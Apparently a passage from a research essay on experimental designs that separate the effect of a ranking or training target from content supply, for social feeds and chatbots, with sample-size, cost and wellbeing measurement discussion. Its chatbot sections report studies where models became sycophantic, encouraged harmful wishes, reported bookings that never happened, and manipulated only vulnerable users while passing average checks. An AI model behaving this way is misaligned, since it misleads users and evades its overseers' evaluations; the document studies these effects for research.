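Selection can also move content towards the target without any creator learning to adapt. Creators who already make what the ranking rewards gain an audience, and the rest lose theirs or give up. In Bauer and Soulié's data, the seven outlets that rarely used video kept posting much as before, while their share of all engagement fell from 40% to 20%. Checking only whether individual creators change their posts would miss this.

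The feedback that Munger describes does not depend entirely on the ranking, though. Creators can count their likes under a chronological feed too, and an outrageous post may still do well there. Only the difference between what people post under engagement ranking and under chronological ranking is an effect of the target, so evidence that creators chase likes isn't enough to show that engagement ranking is the cause.

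### Designs that let creators respond

A platform could randomise creators instead of readers. It would score posts from half the creators with a reply weight of 10 and posts from the other half with a weight of 1, whoever was reading. Several months later, it would compare what the two groups were posting. Because the groups compete for the same places in the feed, promoting one demotes the other, so the difference between them may exaggerate what would happen if the weight changed for everyone. If creators copied successful rivals in the other group, that would shrink the difference. This design also can't compare readers' wellbeing, because every reader sees posts from both groups.

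Moving readers to a new feed may barely change what creators post until most readers have moved. Suppose an angry version of a post would reach 1,500 people and a calm version 800 if everyone had the ranked feed, while either would reach 1,000 if everyone had a chronological feed. The writer dislikes being angry in public and will post the angry version only if it brings at least 300 extra views. If a share x of readers has the chronological feed, the angry version's advantage is 700 × (1 − x) views, which drops below 300 only when x passes 57%. An experiment that gave half of all users the chronological feed would therefore not change what this writer posts.

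Randomising separate communities, such as forums, schools or language groups, avoids that problem if people mostly read posts from their own community. Everyone in a community gets the same ranking, so its creators have a reason to adapt, and researchers can survey its readers.

Randomising communities gives less precise estimates than randomising individuals, because people in the same community resemble one another. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, researchers need about 6,300 people per group if they randomise individuals. If they randomise communities and survey 200 people in each, they need about 18,800 people in 94 communities per group, assuming 1% of the variation in wellbeing lies between communities. A platform-wide change, such as the one behind Mandile's estimate, is the extreme case, with a single treated community.

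Researchers can also run several versions of one feed side by side. *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) describes a registered trial of this kind on a trending-news feed that the company Graze runs on Bluesky. The researchers planned to assign about 9,000 users to nine "worlds", three for each of three ranking rules, from June 23 to September 23, 2026. One rule ranks posts by the interactions they receive within that world. The other two divide interactions by the number of times people have seen the post, one with light smoothing and the other with heavy smoothing, to stop a few early likes from counting too much.

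With three worlds per rule, Gaffney and colleagues can separate the rule's effect from luck. A post that happens to get early likes in one world rises, gets seen more and collects more likes, while the same post may sink in another world with the same rule. With only one world per rule, that accident would look like an effect of the ranking. Posts leave the feed within 48 hours, so the process restarts continually, and the researchers can compare hourly batches of about 170 posts.

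This design captures how readers' feedback affects the ranking, but probably very little of how creators adapt to it. The same posts enter all nine worlds, and a news outlet has no obvious way to tell which likes came from which rule. To measure adaptation, researchers would have to assign creators to worlds as well, so that each creator posts to one audience and gets feedback only from that audience. The nine worlds would then be nine communities, far too few to detect a small effect on wellbeing.

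The trial's main outcomes are engagement, how concentrated and unpredictable attention is, and the quality of the posts users see. Quality is defined as the rate of positive interactions in a chronological feed, so it is another measure of engagement. A satisfaction survey is a secondary outcome, and the registration lists no measure of wellbeing.

To measure wellbeing, researchers have to add a questionnaire to any of these designs, and in a community experiment they should use it at least three times. In the example at the start of this section, a community that switched to a chronological feed would gain only 0.02 SD at first, because its creators would still be writing for the old ranking. The gain would grow to 0.095 SD as they adapted. Surveys before the switch, a few weeks after it and perhaps a year later could detect both stages. Readers' follow lists would change over the same year,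 so researchers would also need to record everything people post, including what the ranking never shows.

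## Designing an experiment that varies target and content together

An experiment on readers can test whether a ranking makes harmful posts do more damage, though it can't measure how creators adapt. Researchers have to vary the ranking and the posts independently in the same study and then measure wellbeing, which none of the field experiments so far has done. Stray and colleagues tested rankings that re-ordered posts and rankings that replaced or added them, but didn't vary re-ordering and content changes independently.

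The simplest suitable design has four groups. Half the participants get an engagement ranking, and half get a stated-preference ranking, which predicts what they would say they want to see. Within each half, some people get the existing posts and the rest get the same posts without one harmful category, in this example posts about dieting and weight loss.

| | Existing posts | Diet posts removed |
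|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | A | B |
| Stated-preference ranking | C | D |

If each letter is a group's average wellbeing, the experiment gives three estimates:

target effect = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2

supply effect = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2

interaction = (A − C) − (B − D)

The first two are main effects, each averaged over both settings of the other cause. Researchers should also publish all four group averages.

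### Decisions to make before recruiting

The outcome should be chosen first because it determines the timing and the sample size. A combined index of the GAD-7 and PHQ-8 would suit an experiment on diet posts, as long as participants answer it only after their feeds have differed for at least two weeks. It should be the only primary outcome. Stray and colleagues registered ten, and with ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

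Researchers also have to decide who takes part. Suppose removing diet posts improves wellbeing by 0.10 SD among people who would otherwise see them, but only a fifth of users would. The average effect across all users is then 0.02 SD, so a study that recruits from all users needs 25 times as many participants as one that recruits only those who see such posts.

A baseline period follows, in which participants keep their ordinary feeds while the researchers record what participants see and how they feel. Stray and colleagues made this last at least 14 days and used it to introduce the extension's delay gradually, so that slower pages wouldn't immediately drive people away. Many people who installed the extension removed it within a week. Leaving them out could not bias the comparison, because nobody's feed had changed yet.

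All four groups should start with the same pool of candidate posts, assembled without using either target. If researchers shortlist 500 posts by predicted engagement, the stated-preference ranking will contain only posts predicted to be engaging, and the two feeds will be more alike than they should be. Researchers should filter the pool before ranking it. The two rankings also need equally accurate predictions, or the experiment will partly measure the difference in accuracy. To train the stated-preference model, researchers can ask people during the baseline period which posts they want. They should ask all four groups, because answering the questions may change how people use a feed.

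Groups A and C need random removal, as in the toxicity-hiding experiment, so that every group loses some posts. The number removed should match what the other groups lose near the top of the feed. Suppose 25 of the 500 candidates are about dieting and the engagement ranking puts eight of them in the first 50 places. Removing 25 random posts from the pool would take only two or three from those 50 places, so the control group would lose far fewer of the posts people actually read. Researchers should instead remove eight random posts from the first 50, if possible from positions similar to those of the dieting posts. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) reports that users of its feed were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never appeared above fifth place.

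Three months is a sensible minimum for the experiment because users take about that long to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues. Researchers could survey people at six weeks and three months, restore everyone's ordinary feed, and survey them again three months later. Any difference between groups at that point must come from something participants kept, such as the accounts they had started to follow.

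The last step before launch is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan. The plan should fix the outcome, the three comparisons, the rules for excluding people and the exact version of the filter. It should also cover what to do if something breaks. Stray and colleagues had registered engagement per post as a measure, but a software fault spoiled their early counts of Facebook posts viewed, so they reported total engagement instead.

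The treatments should stay the same throughout the experiment. Diverse Approval raised its minimum share of political and social posts from 15% to 20% on October 12, 2024, and lowered it again nine days later. The five rankings also started on different dates between early September and late October. In a two-by-two experiment, all four groups should start together, or an event such as an election will reach them at different stages of treatment.

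### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires an effect 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

Let n be the number of people in each group, and measure wellbeing in SDs. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 1/√n. The interaction adds and subtracts four separate averages, which doubles the standard error to 2/√n. To detect an effect of size d:

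people per group for a main effect = 2.8² / d² = 7.84 / d²

people per group for an interaction = 4 × 7.84 / d² = 31.36 / d²

| Effect size, in SDs | Total sample for a main effect | Total sample for an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,394 | 5,575 |
| 0.10 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 0.05 | 12,544 | 50,176 |

Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD therefore takes 3,136 people per group if it is a main effect and 12,544 if it is an interaction. Suppose engagement ranking does harm only when diet posts are available, and the harm is 0.05 SD. The interaction is then 0.05 SD, but the target's main effect is 0.025 SD, the average of 0.05 and zero. Detecting either one takes 12,544 people per group, or 50,176 in total. So a study with 3,136 per group is a poor choice if amplification is the leading hypothesis, because it will probably miss the effect whichever estimate the researchers choose.

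The next table shows what past experiments could have detected with the same number of people split into four equal groups.

| Experiment | People | Smallest detectable main effect, in SDs | Smallest detectable interaction, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, toxicity hiding | 664 analysed | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Brady and colleagues, Bluesky | 2,000 assigned | 0.13 | 0.25 |
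| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 4,965 in the final survey | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | About 5,000 in a follow-up survey | 0.08 | 0.16 |

None of these studies could have detected an interaction of 0.08 SD, the size in the earlier invented example. Kalra's 231,814 users would have been more than enough, but they are users in the app's logs, not survey respondents.

The table doesn't account for baseline answers, which make real studies more precise. Stray and colleagues used baseline answers and two follow-up surveys, and their standard error for wellbeing was 0.019 SD. With that precision, a study that split their 9,386 participants into four equal groups could have detected a main effect of about 0.05 SD and an interaction of about 0.10 SD. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 SD would still have required enrolling about 35,000 people.

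### What recruitment costs

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues' project, cost $60 to $65 per participant, according to its blog post *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. About $50 of that paid for getting someone to install the extension, and the rest went to the participant. At that price, a study of 12,500 people would cost about $750,000 to $810,000, and one of 50,000 would cost $3 million or more.

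The cost per participant depends on who is counted. The blog post counted about 7,000 participants. Dividing the later paper's total of over $400,000 by the 9,386 people it analyses gives at least $43 each. But only 3,739 people completed the final survey, so each completed survey cost at least $107. The cost per completed survey is probably the most useful figure for a study of wellbeing.

Recruitment may be a tighter limit than money. Only 3.7% of the people who completed Stray and colleagues' screening survey ended up in the study, so the team had to contact over 250,000 people. They say they "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks". At the same rate, a sample of 50,000 would mean screening about 1.35 million people, so recruitment would have to run for many months, with participants starting in batches. Each batch should contain all four groups.

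Some of the cost was avoidable. The team had budgeted $20 per participant, based on a smaller study in 2022, but social media advertisements during the 2024 campaign cost $50 to $90 per installation. Many participants were confused about when they would be paid, which may be why some left immediately. According to an estimate in the blog post, better planning and a panel shared between several studies could halve the cost per participant. The software cost over $400,000 to build, but other teams can reuse it.

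### Where to run it

#### Simulated feeds

Researchers have the most control when they build the site themselves, because they choose every post, its position and how long people spend there. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies of this kind with 7,295 people. Engagement ranking filled the simulated feeds with moral and emotional political posts, and participants came to overestimate how normal it was to post them. Such changes in belief can appear within one session, but a change in depression symptoms takes weeks, and few people would use a simulated site for that long.

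Simulated users cost even less. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), one treatment inserts two news posts into a feed, and another moves the same two posts to first and third place. Comparing the two separates the effect of adding posts from the effect of promoting them. Such a simulation could help a team find mistakes in its ranking code before recruiting anyone, but a language model's answers to the PHQ-8 would not be evidence of how people feel.

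#### Browser extensions

A browser extension lets participants keep their real accounts and friends, but it can only draw on posts the platform has already chosen. On X, researchers could widen this pool by adding posts from the chronological feed, as Milli and colleagues did in their audit. They would then apply their own engagement ranking to both sets of posts.

#### Open networks

On Bluesky, researchers can build the candidate pool from all public posts. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two services that outsiders can run there. A feed generator selects and orders posts, so researchers can use it to vary the optimisation target. A labeler tags posts, and the app hides the tagged posts if the user has chosen that setting, so researchers can use it to vary the content. A labeler should also hide diet posts in every feed a participant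 opens, on a phone as well as a computer, whereas a filter inside a custom feed works only in that feed. However, participants can change their label settings or switch to another feed.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate these experiments highly for realism but poorly for isolation, because participants in different groups can read and reply to one another. They also consider the experiments technically demanding. For example, researchers have to distribute their own version of the app to record what people look at.

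Bluesky's small size is also a problem. Greenwood and Garg estimate that it had just over 1 million daily users in October 2025, so 50,000 participants could be nearly 5% of them. If the filter or the ranking changed what those people posted, it could noticeably change the supply of posts for everyone. Unpaid recruitment is also unlikely to bring in 50,000 people. Greenwood and Garg's feed, which collects posts about research papers, attracted over 1,000 daily users without advertising or payment, but about half of those who got past the consent notices did not return after the first week.

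#### Holdout groups inside platforms

A platform can change both the ranking and the posts on every device, and can enrol 50,000 people without paying them to install software. Many platforms already keep holdout groups, whose members don't receive design changes for a fixed period. Meta withheld advertisements from one group for years, and Twitter withheld personalised feeds from another. Moehring and colleagues propose that the law require platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months and publish the results on retention, user experience and wellbeing. They recommend that each group resemble the user base but include extra people at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users.

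To separate the effect of the ranking's target from that of the posts, a platform would need four groups of users, one for each combination of two rankings and two sets of posts, with everything else the same. An ordinary holdout does not isolate the target, because the rest of the platform may receive dozens of changes in a year. The platform would also have to keep retraining the models behind both rankings. Moehring and colleagues warn that a holdout feed gets worse over time if it is neglected, which makes the current ranking look better than it is. They therefore want independent auditors to inspect both systems.

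Even in a perfect holdout, users get the same content supply as everyone else, and creators adapt that supply to the ranking that most users have. The holdout group's wellbeing is therefore Y(old target, S(new target)), but estimating the full effect of the change requires Y(old target, S(old target)). A longer holdout makes this mismatch worse, because creators have more time to adapt.

### What can go wrong, and how it shows

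| Problem | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Different people drop out of different groups | Response rates differ, or the people who remain had different baseline scores |
| Participants use unaltered feeds on their phones | The altered feed accounts for little of their total screen time |
| The ranking relearns users' tastes | The posts that arrive before filtering become different between groups |
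| Time on the platform changes | Minutes per day differ, there or in other apps |
| The ranking does the filter's job | Group C sees hardly any diet posts |

Dropout can create a false interaction. Suppose neither treatment has any effect, but the most anxious 5% of group A find the surveys tiresome and stop answering. If scores are bell-shaped, group A's average will look about 0.11 SD better, and the estimated interaction will shift by the same amount, which is more than twice the effect the study was designed to find. A gap of 5 percentage points in response rates is easy to overlook. Stray and colleagues compared response rates and also checked whether treatment changed which kinds of people responded, and found that it did not. A two-by-two experiment needs both checks for each of the four groups.

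Phone use dilutes the effect of changing feeds only on computers. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. If harm is proportional to exposure, a sample of people at that threshold would have to be 11 times as large as a sample of people who use social media only on a computer to detect the effect equally well. Researchers can ask for screen-time records and check whether the effect is larger among people who rarely use a phone. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has a working prototype for Android phones.

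Researchers can most easily prevent relearning on an open network, where they control the ranking. They can train both models on baseline data and then freeze them, or retrain them for all groups on the same schedule.

The optimisation target can affect wellbeing partly through time spent on the platform, so researchers should not adjust the main estimate for that time. If engagement ranking harms people by keeping them up late, comparing only people who spent equal time would remove that harm from the estimate. Researchers should report minutes as a separate outcome, including minutes in other apps.

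People may say they don't want diet posts, in which case a stated-preference ranking will demote them and removing the rest will change little. The experiment may still be sound and the interaction real, but it means the new target works mainly as a filter. Researchers can check for this by counting the diet posts each group saw. They can also compare B with D, where neither ranking has any diet posts to promote.

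## Defining target and supply for a chatbot

A two-by-two experiment on a feed starts with a pool of posts that exists before ranking. A chatbot has no such pool, because it writes each reply when the user sends a message. To measure the effect of a target such as approval or return visits, researchers need something else to hold constant while they change the target. This could be the replies the model would have given before training on that target, the characters that users write for it to play, or the user's own messages.

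### Picking one of several drafts

A chatbot is most like a feed when it writes several draft replies and shows only the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is trained to predict approval or retention. The drafts are the supply, and whatever the reward model predicts is the target.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early test of this method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). GPT-J, an open language model further trained on novels, generated four drafts of each reply. The reward models learned from ordinary user behaviour, namely continuing the conversation and pressing a button to get a different reply (a "retry"). For 30 days, separate groups of at least 10,000 new users each used the chatbot with one of three reward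 models or with none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the group with no reward model, so 30.3% is not a rise of 30.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract links the gain in retention to conversations that were up to 70% longer, but that figure comes from a different test. In the table, the target that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a study of "engagement-trained" chatbots should specify which behaviour the developer rewarded. The length figures also exclude conversations of more than 100 messages, which may involve the users a wellbeing researcher would worry about most.

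All three reward models chose from the same chatbot's drafts, so for a single reply the comparison changes the target but not the supply. After that, the supply also differs between the groups, because users who get different first replies write different second messages, and the chatbot then drafts different answers. The 30-day results therefore include the target's effect on later drafts.

Researchers can avoid this by storing one set of drafts and using two reward models to select from it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did this with 32 drafts per prompt from an early version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 consistently selected more sycophantic replies than the same model with an added request for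 truthful ones. But on two of the three measures, the replies it selected without that request were less sycophantic than drafts taken at random. As with feeds, whether a target looks harmful depends on what it is compared with.

In another test by the same team, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 drafts for each common misconception tested. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic draft about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that always preferred truthful drafts would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because some sets had no truthful drafts. So the supply alone accounts for about 25 of the 75 percentage points, and the choice of target adds the other 50.

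The method still works on recent models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applied it to 32 drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 360 prompts. The prompts were written to invite replies that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices. The paper concluded that a preference model sometimes picks such replies when better ones are available.

Irvine and colleagues also varied both the drafts and the target. They ran their own chatbot and Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J, each with and without a reward model. The table shows conversation length relative to their own chatbot without a reward model.

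| | No reward model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's chatbot | 0 | +36.9% |
| Pygmalion | +16.4% | +54.3% |

The interaction is 54.3 − 36.9 − 16.4, or about 1 percentage point, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the two separate effects. If they had multiplied, the combined effect would have been about 59%. Each estimate has a margin of about 3 points, so the data don't clearly show whether the effects add or multiply. This is the same kind of two-by-two design proposed for feeds, but with conversation length as the outcome. The interaction for wellbeing could be much larger, because two chatbots could hold people's attention equally well while only one drafts replies that upset people.

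### Characters and messages that people write

Some content in companion apps comes from other users. On Character.AI, people create characters for one another to talk to, usually by writing a greeting that opens the conversation. Lee and Joseph (2026) collected 2.1 million English greetings by about a million creators for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. At least a quarter of the characters came from existing fandoms. Common storylines included arranged marriages and toxic relationships, and the greetings often gave the user less power than the other people in the story.

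A platform can remove or promote these characters, as it can posts, without retraining the model, and the same character can run on models trained for different targets. Researchers could therefore hide toxic-relationship characters from a random half of users, and independently give a random half a model trained on retention. As in a feed, creators may write more of the kinds of characters that attract the most chats, and an experiment on individual users would miss this effect.

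But a character provides only part of what the user reads. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a detailed definition, so the model has to generate most of what they say. Hiding the toxic-relationship characters would not stop a user from asking another character to act out the same story. Researchers can treat characters as supply and vary them, but holding them fixed leaves most of the content free to change.

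The user's messages shape the rest. Researchers can hold these fixed by sending the same written messages to several models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when the model should correct the user. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the supposed user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Stored information about a user can evidently change a system's replies without any change in its training.

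Fixed messages can't be used to measure wellbeing, because no real user receives the replies. In a real conversation, only the first message is certain to be free of the chatbot's influence. If a retention-trained chatbot encourages people to dwell on their loneliness, they will write lonelier messages, and comparing only users who wrote similar messages would hide some of the harm. Researchers should instead record people's mood and reasons for using the app beforehand, and check whether the optimisation target affects some groups more than others.

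### How training reweights replies

Chai's researchers described picking drafts as a first step towards training the chatbot itself. The company's *AI Post Training* page now refers to models "optimizing for user retention". After such training, the chatbot can write a high-scoring reply straight away, so there may be no set of drafts to inspect. The natural stand-in for supply is then all the replies the original model could have given and the probability of each.

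The standard training goal is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. β is therefore the weight on staying close to the original, and a smaller β lets training change the model more. For a given message, the probabilities that best meet this goal are:

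trained probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula is much older than chatbots, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the same form the Boltzmann distribution.

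Suppose a user says good night. The chatbot can say good night back, or give a clingy reply that begs the user to stay. The clingy reply keeps more people talking, so its reward is higher by 3β. Since exp(3) is about 20, training multiplies the odds of a clingy reply by 20. If the original model gave one 10% of the time, the new probability is:

(0.10 × 20.1) / (0.10 × 20.1 + 0.90) = 0.69

| Clingy replies before training | After training | Increase, in percentage points |
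|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 17% | 16 |
| 10% | 69% | 59 |
| 50% | 95% | 45 |

The same target raises the rate of clingy replies by 59 percentage points in the model that starts at 10% and by 16 points in the model that starts at 1%. Its effect therefore depends on the starting model, just as a ranking's effect depends on the available posts. If we treat the two models as two supplies, the interaction is 59 − 16, or 43 points. There is no interaction in odds, because training multiplies the odds by 20 in both models. A developer who wants fewer clingy replies can either change the reward or start with a model that rarely writes them, though here the model that starts at 1% still reaches 17%.

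*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. (Its β is the inverse of the one here.) If p is the original probability of a sycophantic reply, the paper shows that a small amount of training changes it in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between sycophantic and other replies. For a given reward difference, the change is largest when p is 1/2. The paper concludes that this kind of optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it.

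In tests of public reward models on questions where the user had stated a wrong answer, agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting them on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking from more drafts made replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. An average over all questions could therefore show little change while some users got much worse answers.

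Picking the best of four drafts also reweights the original model's replies, but it can't make any reply more than four times as likely. Even if a reward model always scored clingy replies highest, a chatbot that drafts them 10% of the time would show one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Training reaches 69% in the example, so results from Chai's method may understate the effect of training the model directly on the same target.

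### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

The original model is a poor neutral baseline, because earlier training has already shaped it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

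This suggests that training on approval adds little, but approval had already influenced the earlier stages. Much of the example data used in those stages came from commercial models that had themselves been trained on people's preferences. A before-and-after comparison counts any sycophancy inherited this way as part of the supply. Chronological feeds have the same problem when they include posts written for an engagement ranking. Nobody knows how much sycophancy was inherited, but inheritance can't explain all of it, since even the models trained on little besides raw text agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

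A chatbot's replies also build on its earlier ones, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next, and a system with memory can carry it into later sessions. A post in a feed stays as its author wrote it, whatever the user saw before. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, found an example of this build-up while training Meta's models for user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns. Clinginess might build up in the same way, though they didn't test it.

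The formula also treats each message separately, as if training could change only the reply to "good night". A real model uses the same parameters for every reply, so training changes its behaviour beyond the cases that earn a reward. In OLMo 3, one of Yang and colleagues' models, the final training stage rewarded verifiably correct answers, yet agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points. Meta's social chat training came with worse performance on other tasks. One version scored 66.6% on a coding test, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model it came from. That version had gone through several kinds of training, so the engagement target may not explain the whole drop.

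Such side effects could affect wellbeing more than the changes the developer intended. A model trained to keep people chatting in the evening might also become more flattering about their business plans. Searching the original model's drafts for clingy replies would not reveal this.

### Training copies of one model on different targets

The nearest thing to a clean test is to copy one starting model, train the copies on different targets with everything else equal, and randomly assign users to them. If m is the starting model, the target effect is:

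target effect = Y(retention, m) − Y(comparison target, m)

This includes the side effects of training and how replies build on one another, because both follow from the choice of target. To estimate the supply effect as well, researchers could repeat the training from a second starting model that rarely gives clingy replies. They could then compare the four resulting chatbots using the same two-by-two analysis as for a feed.

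Comparing a retention-trained chatbot with an untrained copy would show the overall effect of retention training, but not whether training on a different reward would have had the same side effects. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, suggests rewarding delayed outcomes such as clarity, regret and progress towards goals, which could serve as the comparison target. Researchers who do this should measure the final result with a different questionnaire, because they will have trained one copy to score well on the questionnaire used for its reward.

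"Everything else equal" covers more than it might seem to:

- **Training conversations:** Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on recent conversations and the other on conversations with older versions. The recent ones led to 10.6% more engagement among active users, with no change of target. If each copy keeps learning from its own users, this difference will grow, so researchers should either freeze the conversations or count the feedback as part of the effect.
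- **Strength of training:** Two rewards may use different scales, so the same β can push one copy much further than the other. Researchers should match how far each copy moves from the original, measured by the KL divergence.
- **Accuracy of the reward models:** A higher score doesn't always mean more of the target. Meta's reward model for user conversations preferred the twelfth version's replies 70.7% of the time, but engagement among its active users fell by 2.9%.
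- **The product:** Characters, memory and notifications should be the same, and so should speed. In Chai's tests, one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Training also involves chance, so researchers should train several copies of the chatbot for each target and divide users among them. The Bluesky news-feed trial had several "worlds" for each ranking rule for the same reason.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this design for a chatbot's behaviour. They trained copies of a small Llama model using an AI judge with written grading criteria. One set emphasised a value such as supportiveness or empathy, and its counterpart played it down. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often.

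Since the starting model was the same, this is good evidence that a change of target alone can make a chatbot more sycophantic. It is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a product, because the team had searched for values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random moved the model in both directions. No users talked to the copies, so the experiment can't show whether an extra 3 points of inappropriate agreement would make anyone feel worse.

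## Testing chatbots trained on approval or retention

Most chatbot research, like Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, tests only one of the two steps linking a training target to users' wellbeing. Some researchers change what a model is trained to maximise and record how its replies change. Others change the replies, or how people use the chatbot, and record the effects on users. Critics of companion apps often cite both kinds of study as if together they showed that training for retention harms users.

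### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that training a chatbot for user approval can produce harmful replies. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, as if giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. The team trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

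| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Report a booking that didn't exist |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

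These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family developed them too. But the simulated users had instructions to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up for risky choices, where the harmful option always turned out well for the user, is unrealistic. If feedback does reward harmful replies, training will probably teach the model to give them.

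A small number of such users may be enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a second version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It scored no differently from the starting model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and a company that checked only average behaviour would have missed the problem.

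The remedies did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference to the therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The team also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, a feed that filters out one kind of post can promote the next most engaging kind.

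The conversations were only one or two turns long because training over ten turns was unstable. The experiment therefore tested training on approval of a reply. Training on return visits over several weeks could produce quite different behaviour.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025 and started to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

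OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also included memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the sycophancy. The changes may have interacted, or several small effects may have added up. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a two-by-two test of the thumbs signal and the other changes.

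Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

By their account, engineers made many candidate versions, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. In its own account, OpenAI agrees that it put good test results ahead of its testers' doubts, but it describes the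 data only as feedback, preferences and "usage patterns".

So a retention signal can shape a chatbot even if no reward model predicts retention. Choosing the finished model that users return to most resembles Chai's method of choosing the best of several drafts, except that the choice is between whole models. Choosing once from a handful of candidates has a limited effect, but a company makes a similar choice with every update.

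The incident provides little evidence about wellbeing. HH was the default for only a few days, too short a time to measure its effects with a questionnaire such as the GAD-7. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a serious warning, but they can't isolate the effect of HH, because the reporting covers months when other versions were the default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version the company restored was also too sycophantic. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

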